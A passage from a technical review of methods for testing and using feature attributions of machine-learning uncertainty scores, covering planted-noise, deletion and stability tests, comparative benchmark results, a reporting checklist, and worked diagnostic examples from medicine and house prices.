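A repeatable explanation can still attribute uncertainty to the wrong features. One way to test for this is to create uncertainty with a known source and check whether the explanation attributes it to that source.

Adding noise to a feature of a test input is not enough if the score measures aleatoric uncertainty. The model receives a single number, and nothing about that number reveals that it is noisy. The noise has to be in the training data:

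1. Add a column of random numbers to the table.
2. Add noise to the outcomes, with a standard deviation that depends on the new column.
3. Retrain the model, and check on held-out data that the uncertainty score rises and falls with the planted noise.
4. Explain the score, and record the column's rank.

Iversen and colleagues used this approach to test explanations of the variance output that they add to a regression network. They planted five noise features in each dataset and measured what share of them appeared among the five top-ranked features for each input. They compared SHAP, integrated gradients and LRP on the variance output with two alternatives. One was SHAP on a second model trained to predict the size of the errors. The other was CLUE, a counterfactual method, with each feature scored by how much CLUE changed it. The table also gives the share that random rankings would achieve.

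| Data | SHAP | Integrated gradients | LRP | SHAP on second model | CLUE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine, 16 features | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Ailerons, 45 features | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Simulated, 75 features, simple noise | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Simulated, 75 features, complex noise | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

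SHAP on the variance output did best in all four rows. CLUE's score of 0.38 on red wine is unimpressive compared with chance.

The results also depend on which inputs one explains. In the simulated data, the top five features in CLUE's average ranking included 85% of the planted features over the 200 most uncertain inputs, but only 5% over 200 random inputs. Integrated gradients still ranked nearly all the planted features in the top five for the least uncertain inputs, but those features' share of the total attribution was only 19%, compared with 51% for the most uncertain inputs. It is therefore worth testing at several levels of uncertainty and reporting shares as well as ranks.

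Iversen and colleagues built an image dataset called MNIST+U. Each image contains a white digit and a grey digit, and the label is a random number whose mean is the white digit and whose standard deviation is the grey one. An accurate explanation of the variance should therefore highlight the grey digit. LRP placed 94% of its attribution there, SHAP on the second model 55%, DeepSHAP on the variance output 54% and CLUE 43%. Integrated gradients placed 38% there and 62% on the white digit. SHAP's lead on tables did not carry over to images, so the planted test should use the same kind of data as the real task.

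Brown and Talbert tested explanations of epistemic uncertainty, which requires gaps in the training data rather than noise. According to Schiller and colleagues, Brown and Talbert trained a model on a simulated table with two features, each confined to a fixed range. They then gave it inputs with a value outside the range and counted how often the out-of-range feature received the largest uncertainty attribution. When only one of the two features is out of range, guessing would succeed half the time, so a success rate of 60% would be only slightly better than chance, whereas in a table with 50 features it would be far better.

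A failure in either kind of test may come from the model rather than the attribution method. Some networks remain confident far outside their training data, and a network trained on too few examples may never learn the planted noise. In both cases, a correct attribution would assign almost no uncertainty to the planted feature, so the check in step 3 matters.

A method that passes the planted-feature test may still attribute a real model's uncertainty to the wrong features. Iversen and colleagues planted features that affected only the noise in their simulated data, whereas a real feature often affects both the prediction and its uncertainty. The test also requires retraining the model, so passing it shows that the method works on a similar model, not that its explanation of the original model is right.

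An irrelevant column is a useful control. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), SHAP explanations of predictions gave irrelevant columns a larger share of the attribution when epistemic uncertainty was high than when it was low. These attributions may still be accurate. If ensemble members have learned different accidental patterns from an irrelevant column, that column does contribute to their disagreement.

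### Removing the top-ranked features

If an attribution is right, removing the features with large positive values should lower the model's uncertainty. The deletion test that Bley and colleagues used checks this by removing features one at a time and measuring the area under the uncertainty curve. The test should remove features in order of signed value, starting with the largest positive one, because removing a feature with a large negative value should raise the uncertainty.

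This test compares the explanation with the actual model and needs no retraining. Its main weakness is that removing features can itself create uncertainty, as with the mask tokens in the previous section. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that a model's poor behaviour on unrealistic inputs can entirely account for an explanation's apparent success in such tests. The test is also somewhat circular if it uses the same replacement values as the explanation, so it is sensible to repeat it with different values.

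Interactions cause a different problem. In the review containing "great" and "boring", removing one word lowers the entropy, but removing the other raises it back to its original level, so an explanation that correctly identified both words would appear to fail at the second step. You can see this by plotting the whole curve, but not from the area alone.

Iversen and colleagues used a variant that tests whether the predicted variance remains a useful guide to the error. They measured the rank correlation between the variance and the squared error before and after adding noise to the three features ranked most important for the variance. If the ranking is right, the correlation should fall. For SHAP on the variance output, it fell by 0.171 on Ailerons and 0.158 on the simulated data, compared with 0.025 and 0.009 for CLUE.

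On the red wine dataset, which has only 1,599 wines, the change was close to zero for every method. Iversen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning and explaining uncertainty from so little data. If the variance output had little relation to the errors, even a perfect explanation of it would have failed this test.

One can also retrain the model without the top-ranked features, which avoids unrealistic inputs. But retraining takes a lot of compute, and it measures the uncertainty of a new model rather than the one being explained.

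### Altering the input slightly

Two nearly identical inputs with similar uncertainty should usually get similar explanations. A common measure is the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert},$$

where $x'$ ranges over inputs close to $x$. For continuous features, Iversen and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each of 200 inputs, moving every feature by up to 1% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients on the variance output were generally steadier than the other methods, although the order varied between datasets.

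Comparing methods in this way is risky because $L$ depends on units, so multiplying a score by ten multiplies $L$ by ten. The added output in this benchmark predicts a variance, the second model predicts the logarithm of squared errors, and CLUE returns changes to the input, so their values of $L$ are on different scales. Dividing each explanation by its total size first would make the comparison fairer.

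An accurate explanation can also have a large $L$. In the logistic model discussed earlier, the entropy is the same at logits of 0.2 and −0.2, but its slope for a feature with a weight of 1 is −0.05 at the first and +0.05 at the second. An accurate local explanation therefore changes sign when the input crosses the decision boundary. An explanation that never changes, however, gets a perfect score of zero.

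The seed should stay fixed during this test, or the result will include sampling noise, which can be larger than the effect being tested. Patel found that changing only the seed altered LIME's rankings more than replacing exact values with coarse bins while keeping the seed fixed. Measuring both kinds of variation shows whether a change in the explanation is large enough to matter.

### Comparing with random rankings

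Many test results look better than they are because random rankings also score above zero. Two random top-three lists from ten features share 0.9 features on average. In the deletion test, removing any three features may lower the uncertainty if the model is more confident about simpler inputs. To account for this, one can repeat the test with many random shuffles of the ranking and report where the real ranking's score falls among the shuffled scores.

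Conti and colleagues included a random explainer in their stability study for this reason. It was often hard to distinguish from DiCE, an established method for generating counterfactuals. On one dataset, the random explainer had at least as many reliably ordered top features as DiCE for 82% of inputs.

Another test checks whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. Sarpong and Commey recommend replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and explaining it again. If the explanation hardly changes, it fails the test. In one of their worked examples, an explanation passes because its cosine similarity with the explanation of the randomized model is below 0.1. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions. For unrelated lists, it is usually close to 0 if they mix positive and negative values, but it can be close to 1 if every value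 is positive, so it is a poor choice for attributions that are variances.

A random ranking of the features is easy to beat in the deletion test. For epistemic uncertainty, two stronger baselines are ranking the features by how far they lie from their averages and ranking them by their ordinary attributions for the prediction. If either baseline does as well as the uncertainty attribution, the uncertainty attribution has added little.

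### Eight metrics on wine and handwritten digits

Schiller and colleagues published the broadest evaluation described here in March 2026, which shows how much these tests can disagree. They tested the variance of each feature's attribution across ensemble members, which is the diagonal of the covariance table described earlier. They did not test LIME or SHAP applied directly to an uncertainty score, but included LIME and sampled SHAP to see whether the metrics would detect the sampling noise that this variance includes.

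The experiments used the Wine Quality dataset, where a small network predicts a wine's rating from 11 measurements, and the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Dropout, which switches off random neurons, produced one ensemble, and dropconnect, which switches off random connections between neurons, produced another. The data were split into five parts, with training on four at a time and 100 test inputs evaluated for each split.

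The table gives the wine results for the dropout ensemble. The third column covers LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, none of which uses random sampling.

| Metric | Better | Three methods without sampling | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity: how evenly the attribution spreads over the features | Lower | 1.70 to 1.72 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Repeatability, cosine | Higher | 0.976 to 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
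| Repeatability, rank correlation | Higher | 0.961 to 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Deletion: area under the uncertainty curve | Lower | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Relative input stability: change after a slight alteration | Lower | 24 to 26 | 4.5 | 510 |
| Relative rank improvement of a feature moved to an extreme value | Higher | 0.715 to 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Agreement with a calculated approximation, cosine | Higher | 0.71 to 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
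| Agreement with a calculated approximation, rank correlation | Higher | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

SHAP's repeated runs are nearly identical by the cosine repeatability score but unrelated by the rank score. The complexity score, which is the entropy of the attribution, explains why. Its maximum for 11 features is $\log 11 = 2.398$, so SHAP's score of 2.378 means that all 11 features received almost the same amount. Eleven independent random numbers that scatter around a common average by about a fifth of that average have an entropy of about 2.38, and repeated draws have a cosine of about 0.96. SHAP's scores are therefore what we would expect if almost all of the variance came from sampling noise of similar size in every feature.

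Noise also explains SHAP's good score for input stability. That metric divides each change by the size of the attribution, so features with attributions close to zero can produce enormous values. Sampling noise keeps SHAP's variances away from zero. Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme inputs dominated the averages and advise against relying on those averages.

For the rank-improvement test, the researchers moved one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its average, which is a shift in value and not added noise. The score for each feature is

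$$\frac{\text{rank before} - \text{rank after}}{\text{rank before}},$$

where rank 1 is the largest attribution. The score penalizes falls more than it rewards rises. A move from 11th to 1st earns 0.91, while a move from 1st to 11th costs 10. Averaging over the 11 features gives three useful reference points: 0.73 if the altered feature always comes first, −0.65 if the rankings are random, and −2.02 if it always comes last.

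Measured against these reference points, the methods without sampling scored almost the maximum. SHAP's −0.498 is slightly better than random, so the negative sign does not show that SHAP ranks altered features low. LIME's −2.012 is very close to the score for always ranking the altered feature last. Random noise cannot produce such a consistent result, so the cause was probably something about how this version of LIME handled extreme values.

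The near-perfect scores also warrant some caution, because a rule that ignored the model and ranked features by their distance from the average would score about as well. For a linear model, the variance of a feature's attribution grows with the square of the feature's value, so moving a standardized feature from 1 to 4 multiplies that variance by 16.

The methods' deletion scores differed little. SHAP and LIME scored 8% to 9% worse than the others with dropout, and about 5% to 6% worse with dropconnect. Since SHAP's rankings hardly agreed between runs, its score is a rough estimate of what a random ranking would get. From the scores alone, we can't tell whether the deletion test was insensitive or even the repeatable rankings had limited success in finding the features whose removal reduces uncertainty.

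The last two metrics compare the attributions with a formula for how dropout should change each explanation, based on a linear approximation. When the ensemble used dropconnect, agreement rose to about 0.98 or more for the three methods without sampling. But the researchers applied dropout to every layer of the network and dropconnect only to the last one, to save computing time, so the better result may reflect an easier approximation. These metrics also work only for this kind of attribution.

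On the digits, the researchers left out LIME and the sampling version of SHAP because of their computing time, and added GradientSHAP, which averages gradients, to the other three methods. All four had rank correlations of 1.000 between runs. With dropout, their deletion scores ranged only from 0.745 to 0.749. When the researchers inverted the colours of 25 patches per image, the rank-improvement score was negative for every method, between −0.14 and −0.44. A fall in rank lowers this score more than a rise increases it, so a slightly negative average does not mean that most patches fell.

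Schiller and colleagues then tested the metrics by checking whether each one ranked the methods in the same order across inputs. Deletion was very consistent on wine, with a correlation of 0.85, but not on the digits, where it was 0.26. Rank improvement fell from 0.62 on wine to 0.03 on the digits. Rank improvement and agreement with the formula are both supposed to measure whether a method attributes uncertainty to the right features, but they were almost uncorrelated. The researchers conclude that no single metric is sufficient. The wine results support this, since SHAP would look excellent on two of the eight metrics and useless on others.

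The poor repeatability of LIME and SHAP in this study does not settle whether the direct approach is repeatable. Taking the variance across ensemble members makes sampling noise matter more, as explained earlier. When they explain one output of one model, the same methods are often fairly repeatable, as in Patel's comparison of LIME and KernelSHAP. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.889, on a scale from 0 to 1, between ten LIME runs on each of 100 images with fixed patches. However, those studies explained predictions, so a direct attribution of entropy or variance needs its own repeatability test.

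### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting feature attributions, which covers the model and its output, the features, the baseline, the method's settings and the results of tests. An uncertainty attribution also needs a definition of the score and evidence that it is related to errors. The table adapts their list, with an invented example about house prices.

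| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and training data | Ten neural networks with different seeds, trained on 20,000 sales |
| Uncertainty score, units and sign | Variance of the ten predicted prices, in squared thousands of euros; positive values mean more disagreement |
| Evidence that the score is useful | Rank correlation of 0.41 with absolute error on 2,000 held-out sales |
| Features and grouping | Twelve columns, with latitude and longitude grouped, so 11 features |
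| Method, baseline and settings | KernelSHAP with all 2,048 subsets; missing values from 200 random training rows, ignoring correlations |
| Choice of inputs | The 50 held-out houses with the highest variance |
| Repeatability | 20 samples of background rows; average and spread of every value; median rank correlation 0.93 |
| Planted uncertainty | After retraining without houses above 250 m², variance rose for 48 of 50 such houses, and size ranked first for 41 of the 48; chance is 1 in 11 |
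| Deletion | Variance fell by 38% after removing the top three features, compared with 9% for random rankings |
| Slight alterations | Median rank correlation of 0.90 after moving every feature by up to 1% of its range, with the seed fixed |
| Known weaknesses | Size and number of rooms are strongly correlated, so some copies describe implausible houses |

The entry on repeatability should include features outside the top few, so that a reader can tell whether the third feature ranked only slightly above the fourth. Researchers should list software versions with the settings, because LIME and SHAP packages have defaults that affect the result. They should also report the tests the attribution failed. For example, if it passed the repeatability test but did no better than random rankings in the deletion test, a reader could trust that another run would give the same list, but would have little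 reason to think the list explains the uncertainty.

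## Using the explanations to diagnose a model

An uncertainty attribution can suggest why a model is uncertain about a group of inputs. Testing this suggestion requires acting on it, for example by repairing an input or retraining the model, and then checking whether the model makes fewer errors.

### From alarm to remedy

Suppose a hospital uses an ensemble to predict kidney disease from inputs that include creatinine, a waste product in the blood, measured in milligrams per decilitre. A new clinic starts sending its results in micromoles per litre, so a normal value of 0.9 arrives as 80. Nobody at the hospital knows about the change, but the ensemble's members begin to disagree more often.

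1. Gather the uncertain cases. The hospital has set a threshold that 5% of held-out patients exceed. If 120 of the next 1,000 patients exceed it, when chance would give about 50, something has probably changed. The hospital collects these 120 records and a sample of ordinary ones for comparison.
2. Attribute the uncertainty score, with the ordinary patients as the baseline. Suppose the wrong units add 0.30 to each affected patient's score. Replacing 80 with an ordinary value removes the 0.30, so creatinine gets a large attribution. If the replacement values came from other affected patients, they would contain the same mistake, and creatinine would get almost nothing.
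3. Aggregate the attributions. It helps to average both the signed values and the absolute values, because a feature that adds 0.2 for half the patients and subtracts 0.2 for the other half has a signed average of zero. The uncertain cases may also have several causes, so it is worth looking for groups of patients with similar attributions before averaging over everyone.
4. Form a hypothesis about the cause, and at least one rival. A creatinine value of 80 is implausible in the hospital's units, which suggests a mistake in the data. The rival hypothesis is that the clinic treats much sicker patients than the hospital does.
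5. Test the hypothesis with an intervention. If the units are wrong, converting them should return the scores to normal without any retraining. If the patients really are sicker, the conversion will make their values absurdly low, and the ensemble will need labelled records from similar patients instead.
6. Measure the change in error as well as in uncertainty, using patients whose diagnosis is known and whose records played no part in the earlier steps. The hospital should also check each group of patients separately, in case the remedy increases the uncertainty bias described earlier.

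Retraining can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so lower uncertainty alone doesn't show that a remedy worked. If errors fall and uncertainty doesn't, the remedy is worth keeping, but the explanation of the uncertainty was probably wrong or incomplete. Any retrained model also needs a new calibration check.

Retraining also needs a control, because the most uncertain cases tend to become less uncertain even when the model hasn't improved. Suppose half of the variation in an uncertainty score comes from the inputs and half from the random seeds used in training. If the average score is 0.20 and the selected cases average 0.40, we would expect their average to fall to about 0.30 after retraining on the same data with new seeds. Only a further drop can be attributed to new data. A second control, retraining with the same number of randomly chosen new examples, shows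 whether the examples chosen using the attribution helped more than random ones.

*SEVI* (2026) includes a well-controlled test of this kind on a reinforcement-learning system that uses epistemic uncertainty to decide when to intervene and recover. The researchers recorded 200 runs that ended in failure, trained separate versions of the uncertainty estimator on 20, 100 and all 200 of them, and compared the versions on the same 50 held-out runs. Uncertainty was highest with 20 training runs and lowest with 200 at every stage of the comparison. Only the amount of relevant data differed, so the extra data probably lowered the uncertainty. The hospital could use the same design with records from the new clinic, but it would also need to track errors, which this experiment did not do.

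Sometimes the warning sign is a change in the average prediction, such as a fall in a bank's loan approval rate, even though the model may be no less certain than before. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to attribute such a change to subgroups of the data that have become more or less common. Decision trees define the subgroups, so the method might attribute the fall in approvals to a rise in applicants with low incomes and short credit histories.

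### Choosing a remedy

The table lists common causes of uncertainty, with a remedy for each and the result that would support the diagnosis.

| Suspected cause | Kind of uncertainty | Remedy to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty input outside the training range | Epistemic | Repair the input | Uncertainty and error fall without retraining |
| Genuine cases that are rare in the training data | Epistemic | Label similar cases and retrain | Both fall on new cases of the same kind, by more than in the controls |
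| Missing or imprecise information | Aleatoric | Measure another feature, or the same one more precisely | Both fall after retraining with the new measurement |
| Unreliable labels | Mostly aleatoric | Check the labels or get second opinions | Both fall after retraining on the corrected labels |
| An outcome that is partly random | Aleatoric | Report a wider range or ask a person to decide | More data and more features make little difference |

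Comparing the total epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty over a dataset can help in deciding what new data to pay for. *JUCAL* explains that collecting more labelled examples is more promising if epistemic uncertainty dominates, and measuring more features if aleatoric uncertainty does. Measuring more features depends on having good candidates for them. Zhu and colleagues treat high epistemic uncertainty as an explanation in its own right. Attributing that uncertainty to features also shows which of them make the input unfamiliar, and so which examples to look for.

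*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives similar advice for a system that classifies reviews. If both kinds of uncertainty are low, the system can act automatically. If only epistemic uncertainty is high, the review is a good candidate for labelling. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, a person should look at it, because readers may reasonably disagree about the label even when the model's answer is sensible. The guidelines list typos, rare grammar and conflicting opinions about different aspects as cases that need more data. A mixed review therefore doesn't always indicate aleatoric uncertainty, because people may agree on its label and the model may have seen too few similar reviews to learn the rule.

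Noisy labels complicate the choice because they also increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose we estimate the average house price in a district from four sales, and individual prices have a standard deviation of €40,000. The standard error of the average is then €20,000. We could halve it by using sixteen sales or by halving the standard deviation of the prices, for example by adjusting them for floor area, so the cheaper option is the better choice here.

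Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, propose two estimates that help with this choice. Both use a linear approximation of the trained neural network near its learned weights to estimate how much a prediction would vary if the training data had been different. The first assumes the same noise everywhere, so it is high for inputs far from the training data. The second weights each training example by the square of the model's error on it, so it is sensitive to noisy regions. On California house prices, they used the estimates to map the districts where training data was scarce and those where prices were noisy. LIME or SHAP could explain either estimate, and a feature with a large attribution for only the first would suggest collecting more data.

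### House prices after a shift

Mougan and Nielsen studied models already in use, where the true outcomes may arrive late or never. They wanted to detect when a model's predictions had become worse and to find the features responsible. Their uncertainty score was the width of the bootstrap prediction interval described earlier.

For the second task, the researchers trained a neural network to predict house prices, with an R² of 0.79 on validation data. They chose two features strongly correlated with price, living area and basement area, and added a column of random noise. They then shifted all three by five standard deviations and calculated the network's uncertainty for the shifted houses. Next, they trained a boosted-tree model to predict this uncertainty from the features, with an R² of 0.94 on held-out data, and applied TreeSHAP to this second model.

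SHAP gave large values to the two areas and little to the random column. The researchers compared SHAP with two standard tests for changes in data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the Population Stability Index (PSI) compares the share of values in each of several bins. Both tests flagged all three columns. The random column had indeed changed, but retraining the model after every alert would sometimes bring no benefit.

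The example shows why explaining uncertainty could be useful for monitoring, but it is weak evidence that the explanation found the cause. The main reasons concern its design:

- Ordinary SHAP values for the predicted price would probably have picked the same two features, since the researchers chose them for their correlation with price.
- According to the method section, the second model learned only from shifted houses. The shift was the same for all of them, so SHAP could explain why some shifted houses were more uncertain than others, but not how much uncertainty the shift itself had added. This is the baseline problem from step 2.
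- The R² of 0.94 measures how well the second model predicted the uncertainty, not how well the uncertainty predicted errors. Nobody knows the true prices of the altered houses, and Mougan and Nielsen themselves warn that shifting a feature by hand is unrealistic because the outcome might have changed too.

The test also uses only one dataset and one shift, and the researchers describe the result as qualitative. A stronger test would shift one feature at a time, count how often that feature ranked first, and compare the result with ordinary SHAP values.

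Their second example, on simulated data, raises a different problem. The outcome was $X_1^2 + X_2$ plus noise, so $X_3$ was irrelevant. All three features were independent, with the same mean of 1 and the same spread. The researchers fitted a linear regression, shifted every feature by 10, and fitted a second linear model to the uncertainty of the original and shifted data. Its coefficients were 0.0348, 0.0050 and 0.0005. By the formula in the paper, the Shapley values at the point (10, 10, 10) are therefore 0.313, 0.045 and 0.005. (The published values are about a tenth of these, in nearly the same proportions.)

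This ranking looks right, but the gap between $X_2$ and $X_3$ should not be there. The uncertainty of a coefficient in a linear regression depends on the spread of its feature and the size of the errors, not on whether the feature affects the outcome. $X_2$ and $X_3$ have the same spread, so shifting either one by 10 should widen the interval by about the same amount. The tenfold gap may be due to chance, because all three features shifted together, which made their effects hard to separate in the second model.

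Like the irrelevant columns discussed earlier, the random column in the house-price example could have contributed to the uncertainty. An attribution near zero is correct only if the network had learned to ignore the column, which the researchers would have to check separately.

### How well uncertainty tracks errors

The evidence is better for Mougan and Nielsen's first task, detecting that predictions have become worse. They used eight real datasets with known outcomes. They sorted each dataset by one feature at a time, trained a model on the middle third and tested it on the whole dataset. The outer thirds contain real values outside the training range, so the researchers didn't have to invent any outcomes.

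They moved a window of 50 rows across the sorted data and compared each monitoring method with the model's squared error, after standardizing both. The table gives the average gap between them in the outer thirds, where a smaller gap is better. For comparison, the average gap would be 1.13 between two unrelated, normally distributed quantities and 0.80 between two with a correlation of 0.5.

| Model | Interval width | K-S | PSI |
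|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Poisson regression | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Decision tree | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Boosted trees | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Interval width did best for five of the six models, but its lead over K-S was often small compared with the variation between datasets. For the neural network, the gap was 0.68 for interval width (standard deviation 0.38) and 0.72 for K-S (standard deviation 0.22). Mougan and Nielsen describe their result for random forests as on par with K-S, but interval width's 0.74 is clearly worse than K-S's 0.50. Interval width is a reasonable alarm when labels are unavailable, though running K-S alongside it would be sensible. The benchmark did not test whether SHAP found the feature responsible, but it could have, because each test sorts the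 data by a known feature.

### Noisy features and rare values

Watson and colleagues tested attributions on a known change. They used four classification datasets, covering breast cancer, diabetes, radar signals and sonar signals, and trained a model with 50 boosted trees on 80% of each. In the remaining 20%, they added a small amount of noise to a randomly chosen feature, then calculated entropy attributions for the original and altered data.

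The altered features received large attributions, some positive and some negative. Both signs are expected because noise can move an input towards the decision boundary or away from it, so the average here should use absolute values. The altered values rarely fell outside the range of the training data, so a simple check for impossible values would have missed most of them.

The researchers present these results as plots. They don't report a success rate over many features or compare the method with a standard test such as K-S. If the published plots came from the Facebook Research script, its faulty entropy formula may also explain some of the difference between the original and altered data. Repeating the experiment with the correct formula, and altering every feature in turn, would show how reliable the method is.

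Once an attribution has identified a feature, the next step is to work out what is unusual about its value. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty explanation of artificial intelligence models by SHAP*, found that the value is often rare in the training data. They used dropout to estimate uncertainty in predicting house prices, classifying satellite images and classifying electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and SHAP attributed more uncertainty to features with rare values.

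Cheng and colleagues take this agreement with common sense as support for the explanations. It gives some support, since predictions should vary more between dropout runs where a model has had little training. But if rarity fully explained the attributions, counting similar training examples would give the same answer without SHAP. The attributions are most useful where they differ from such a count. A rare value may add no uncertainty because the model ignores that feature. Two common values may add a lot because they rarely occur together, as may have happened with high wind power and low demand in the electricity forecasts described earlier.

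The hospital could easily check the hypothesis by counting similar creatinine values in the training data. Even if the value is rare, the remedy remains unclear, because it could be a data error or an accurate measurement from an unusual patient.

### Retraining on missing examples

Bley and colleagues carried the process through to retraining. Using CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, they trained an ensemble of five neural networks to classify each face as male or female. In one experiment they left every photograph of a person with eyeglasses out of the training data, and in another, every photograph of a person with a hat. They then continued training a copy of each ensemble on the omitted photographs.

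Accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2% in the eyeglasses experiment and from 98.0% to 98.3% in the hat experiment, which is about one-seventh fewer errors in each case. These figures are averages over the whole test set. Accuracy for people with eyeglasses or hats would better show whether the new examples fixed the problem.

The researchers applied the diagonal of their covariance table to the pixels to see where the uncertainty came from. The test photographs came with outlines of features such as hair, eyeglasses and hats, which let them add up the uncertainty in each area. Before the extra training, eyeglasses and hats were a main source of uncertainty. Their contribution was much smaller afterwards, which accounted for most of the fall in total uncertainty.

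For each experiment, Bley and colleagues analysed the 100 photographs that contained the missing feature and showed the largest fall in total uncertainty. Because they chose the largest falls, we can infer little about a typical photograph from the size of the fall. Its location is better evidence, because they did not select for falls in the eyeglasses or the hat. They also knew beforehand which feature was missing. In practice, a team would have to identify the eyeglasses from the explanations, find more photographs of people wearing them, and show that these helped more than the same number of other photographs.

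### Deciding which test to order next

When uncertainty comes from missing information, a doctor needs to know which measurement would reduce it most. Watson and colleagues ran a related experiment on their modified Friedman benchmark, where five of the ten features determine the variance of the outcome. They increased the training set to 5,000 samples, deleted up to half of the values at random, retrained the variance model, and ranked the features by absolute Shapley value.

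With half of the values missing, the ranking separated these five features from the other five with an AUC of 0.682, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. This AUC measures the quality of the ranking, not the accuracy of the model's predictions. The experiment did not test whether filling in a missing value made a prediction more certain, so it supports using Shapley values to shortlist measurements, but not to choose one for a particular patient.

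Choosing a test for one patient requires a different calculation, because a test that hasn't been done has no result to attribute uncertainty to. The test's gain is the expected fall in entropy, which is the current entropy minus the average entropy after each possible result, weighted by the results' probabilities. ShaQ does much the same for possible clarifications. Suppose the probability of disease is 0.5, giving an entropy of 0.693 nats. A scan would change the probability to 0.9 or 0.1, and a blood test would change it to 0.6 or 0.4, with equal chances in both cases. The scan has a gain of 0.368 nats and the blood test a gain of 0.020, so the scan is much more informative.

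*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) identifies a bias in choices based on total entropy. Invasive or costly tests, such as spinal fluid tests and PET scans, are often rare in hospital records, so a model has little evidence about what their results mean. Suppose the members of an ensemble disagree so much about the scan that their average probability after it is only 0.58 or 0.42. The scan's apparent gain then falls to 0.013, and the blood test looks better. The extra entropy after the scan is epistemic and would disappear with enough training data. Using only the aleatoric part of the entropy reduces the bias in principle, but experiments by Wimmer and colleagues suggest that estimates of this part are also too high when data is scarce.

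In August, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, proposed an alternative to SHAP that they intend partly as a guide to which tests to prioritize. It is called egRUE, short for Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate. A neural network first compresses a patient's record to a short list of numbers, which it uses to make its prediction. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the original record from the same list. If the reconstruction is poor, the patient is probably unlike those in the training data. The contribution of feature $j$ to the uncertainty is

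$$u_j = |x_j - \hat{x}_j| \cdot \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|},$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstructed value and $\phi_j$ is the feature's attribution for the prediction, calculated from gradients. A feature with a reconstruction error of 0.8 and 60% of the attribution would contribute 0.48. The uncertainty score is the sum of the contributions, so there is nothing left to explain with SHAP, and no need to choose a baseline for missing features in the reconstruction.

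Wang and colleagues' model wrongly predicted that a 71-year-old man had lung cancer. His uncertainty score was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "Smoker", 0.24 from his sex and 0.11 from alcohol. An oncologist commented that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did.

That suggestion is sensible, but it came from the oncologist's knowledge. The value of 0.48 means that the decoder had trouble reconstructing the man's smoking status and that smoking mattered to the prediction. It is not an estimate of how much a more detailed answer would reduce the uncertainty. His sex made the second-largest contribution, even though there is no further test to order for it.

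The method can also miss aleatoric uncertainty. If many patients have nearly identical records but only half develop the disease, the decoder can reconstruct the records well, so the score will be low even though the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. Wang and colleagues prove that the score sets upper and lower limits on the prediction error, but their proof assumes a network with linear, invertible layers.

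On two cancer datasets and two sets of medical images, they compared the score with entropy, dropout, deep ensembles, Bayesian neural networks, evidential classification, posterior networks and Gaussian processes. Entropy was a strong competitor on the cancer data.

| Data | Measure | egRUE | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Correlation with the loss | 0.688 | 0.676 |
| Lung cancer | AUROC for detecting errors | 0.835 | 0.814 |
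| Lung cancer | Error rate when confident | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Colorectal cancer | Correlation with the loss | 0.602 | 0.703 |
| Colorectal cancer | AUROC for detecting errors | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Colorectal cancer | Error rate when confident | 0.016 | 0.000 |

The differences in AUROC are too small to matter. For lung cancer, the standard deviations over ten runs were 0.101 for egRUE and 0.078 for entropy. The method did better on images. Its AUROC for detecting errors on retinal scans was 0.786, compared with 0.757 for deep ensembles. For recognizing retinal scans from a different source, its AUROC was 0.961, compared with 0.742 for a Bayesian neural network. Reconstruction error is best suited to the second task because it measures how unfamiliar an input is.

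The explanations themselves have less support. On the colorectal data, Wang and colleagues removed the features with the largest contributions and retrained the model. It stayed more accurate than when they chose the features by unweighted reconstruction error. This suggests that the model didn't need the features egRUE chose, but it doesn't show whether more information about them would help, which is what a doctor wants to know.

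In a user study, five medical experts judged nine predictions about blood cells. After seeing the uncertainty score but not yet the explanation, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, and in four of those 15 responses the explanation increased confidence in a wrong answer because it matched the expert's own doubts about the image.

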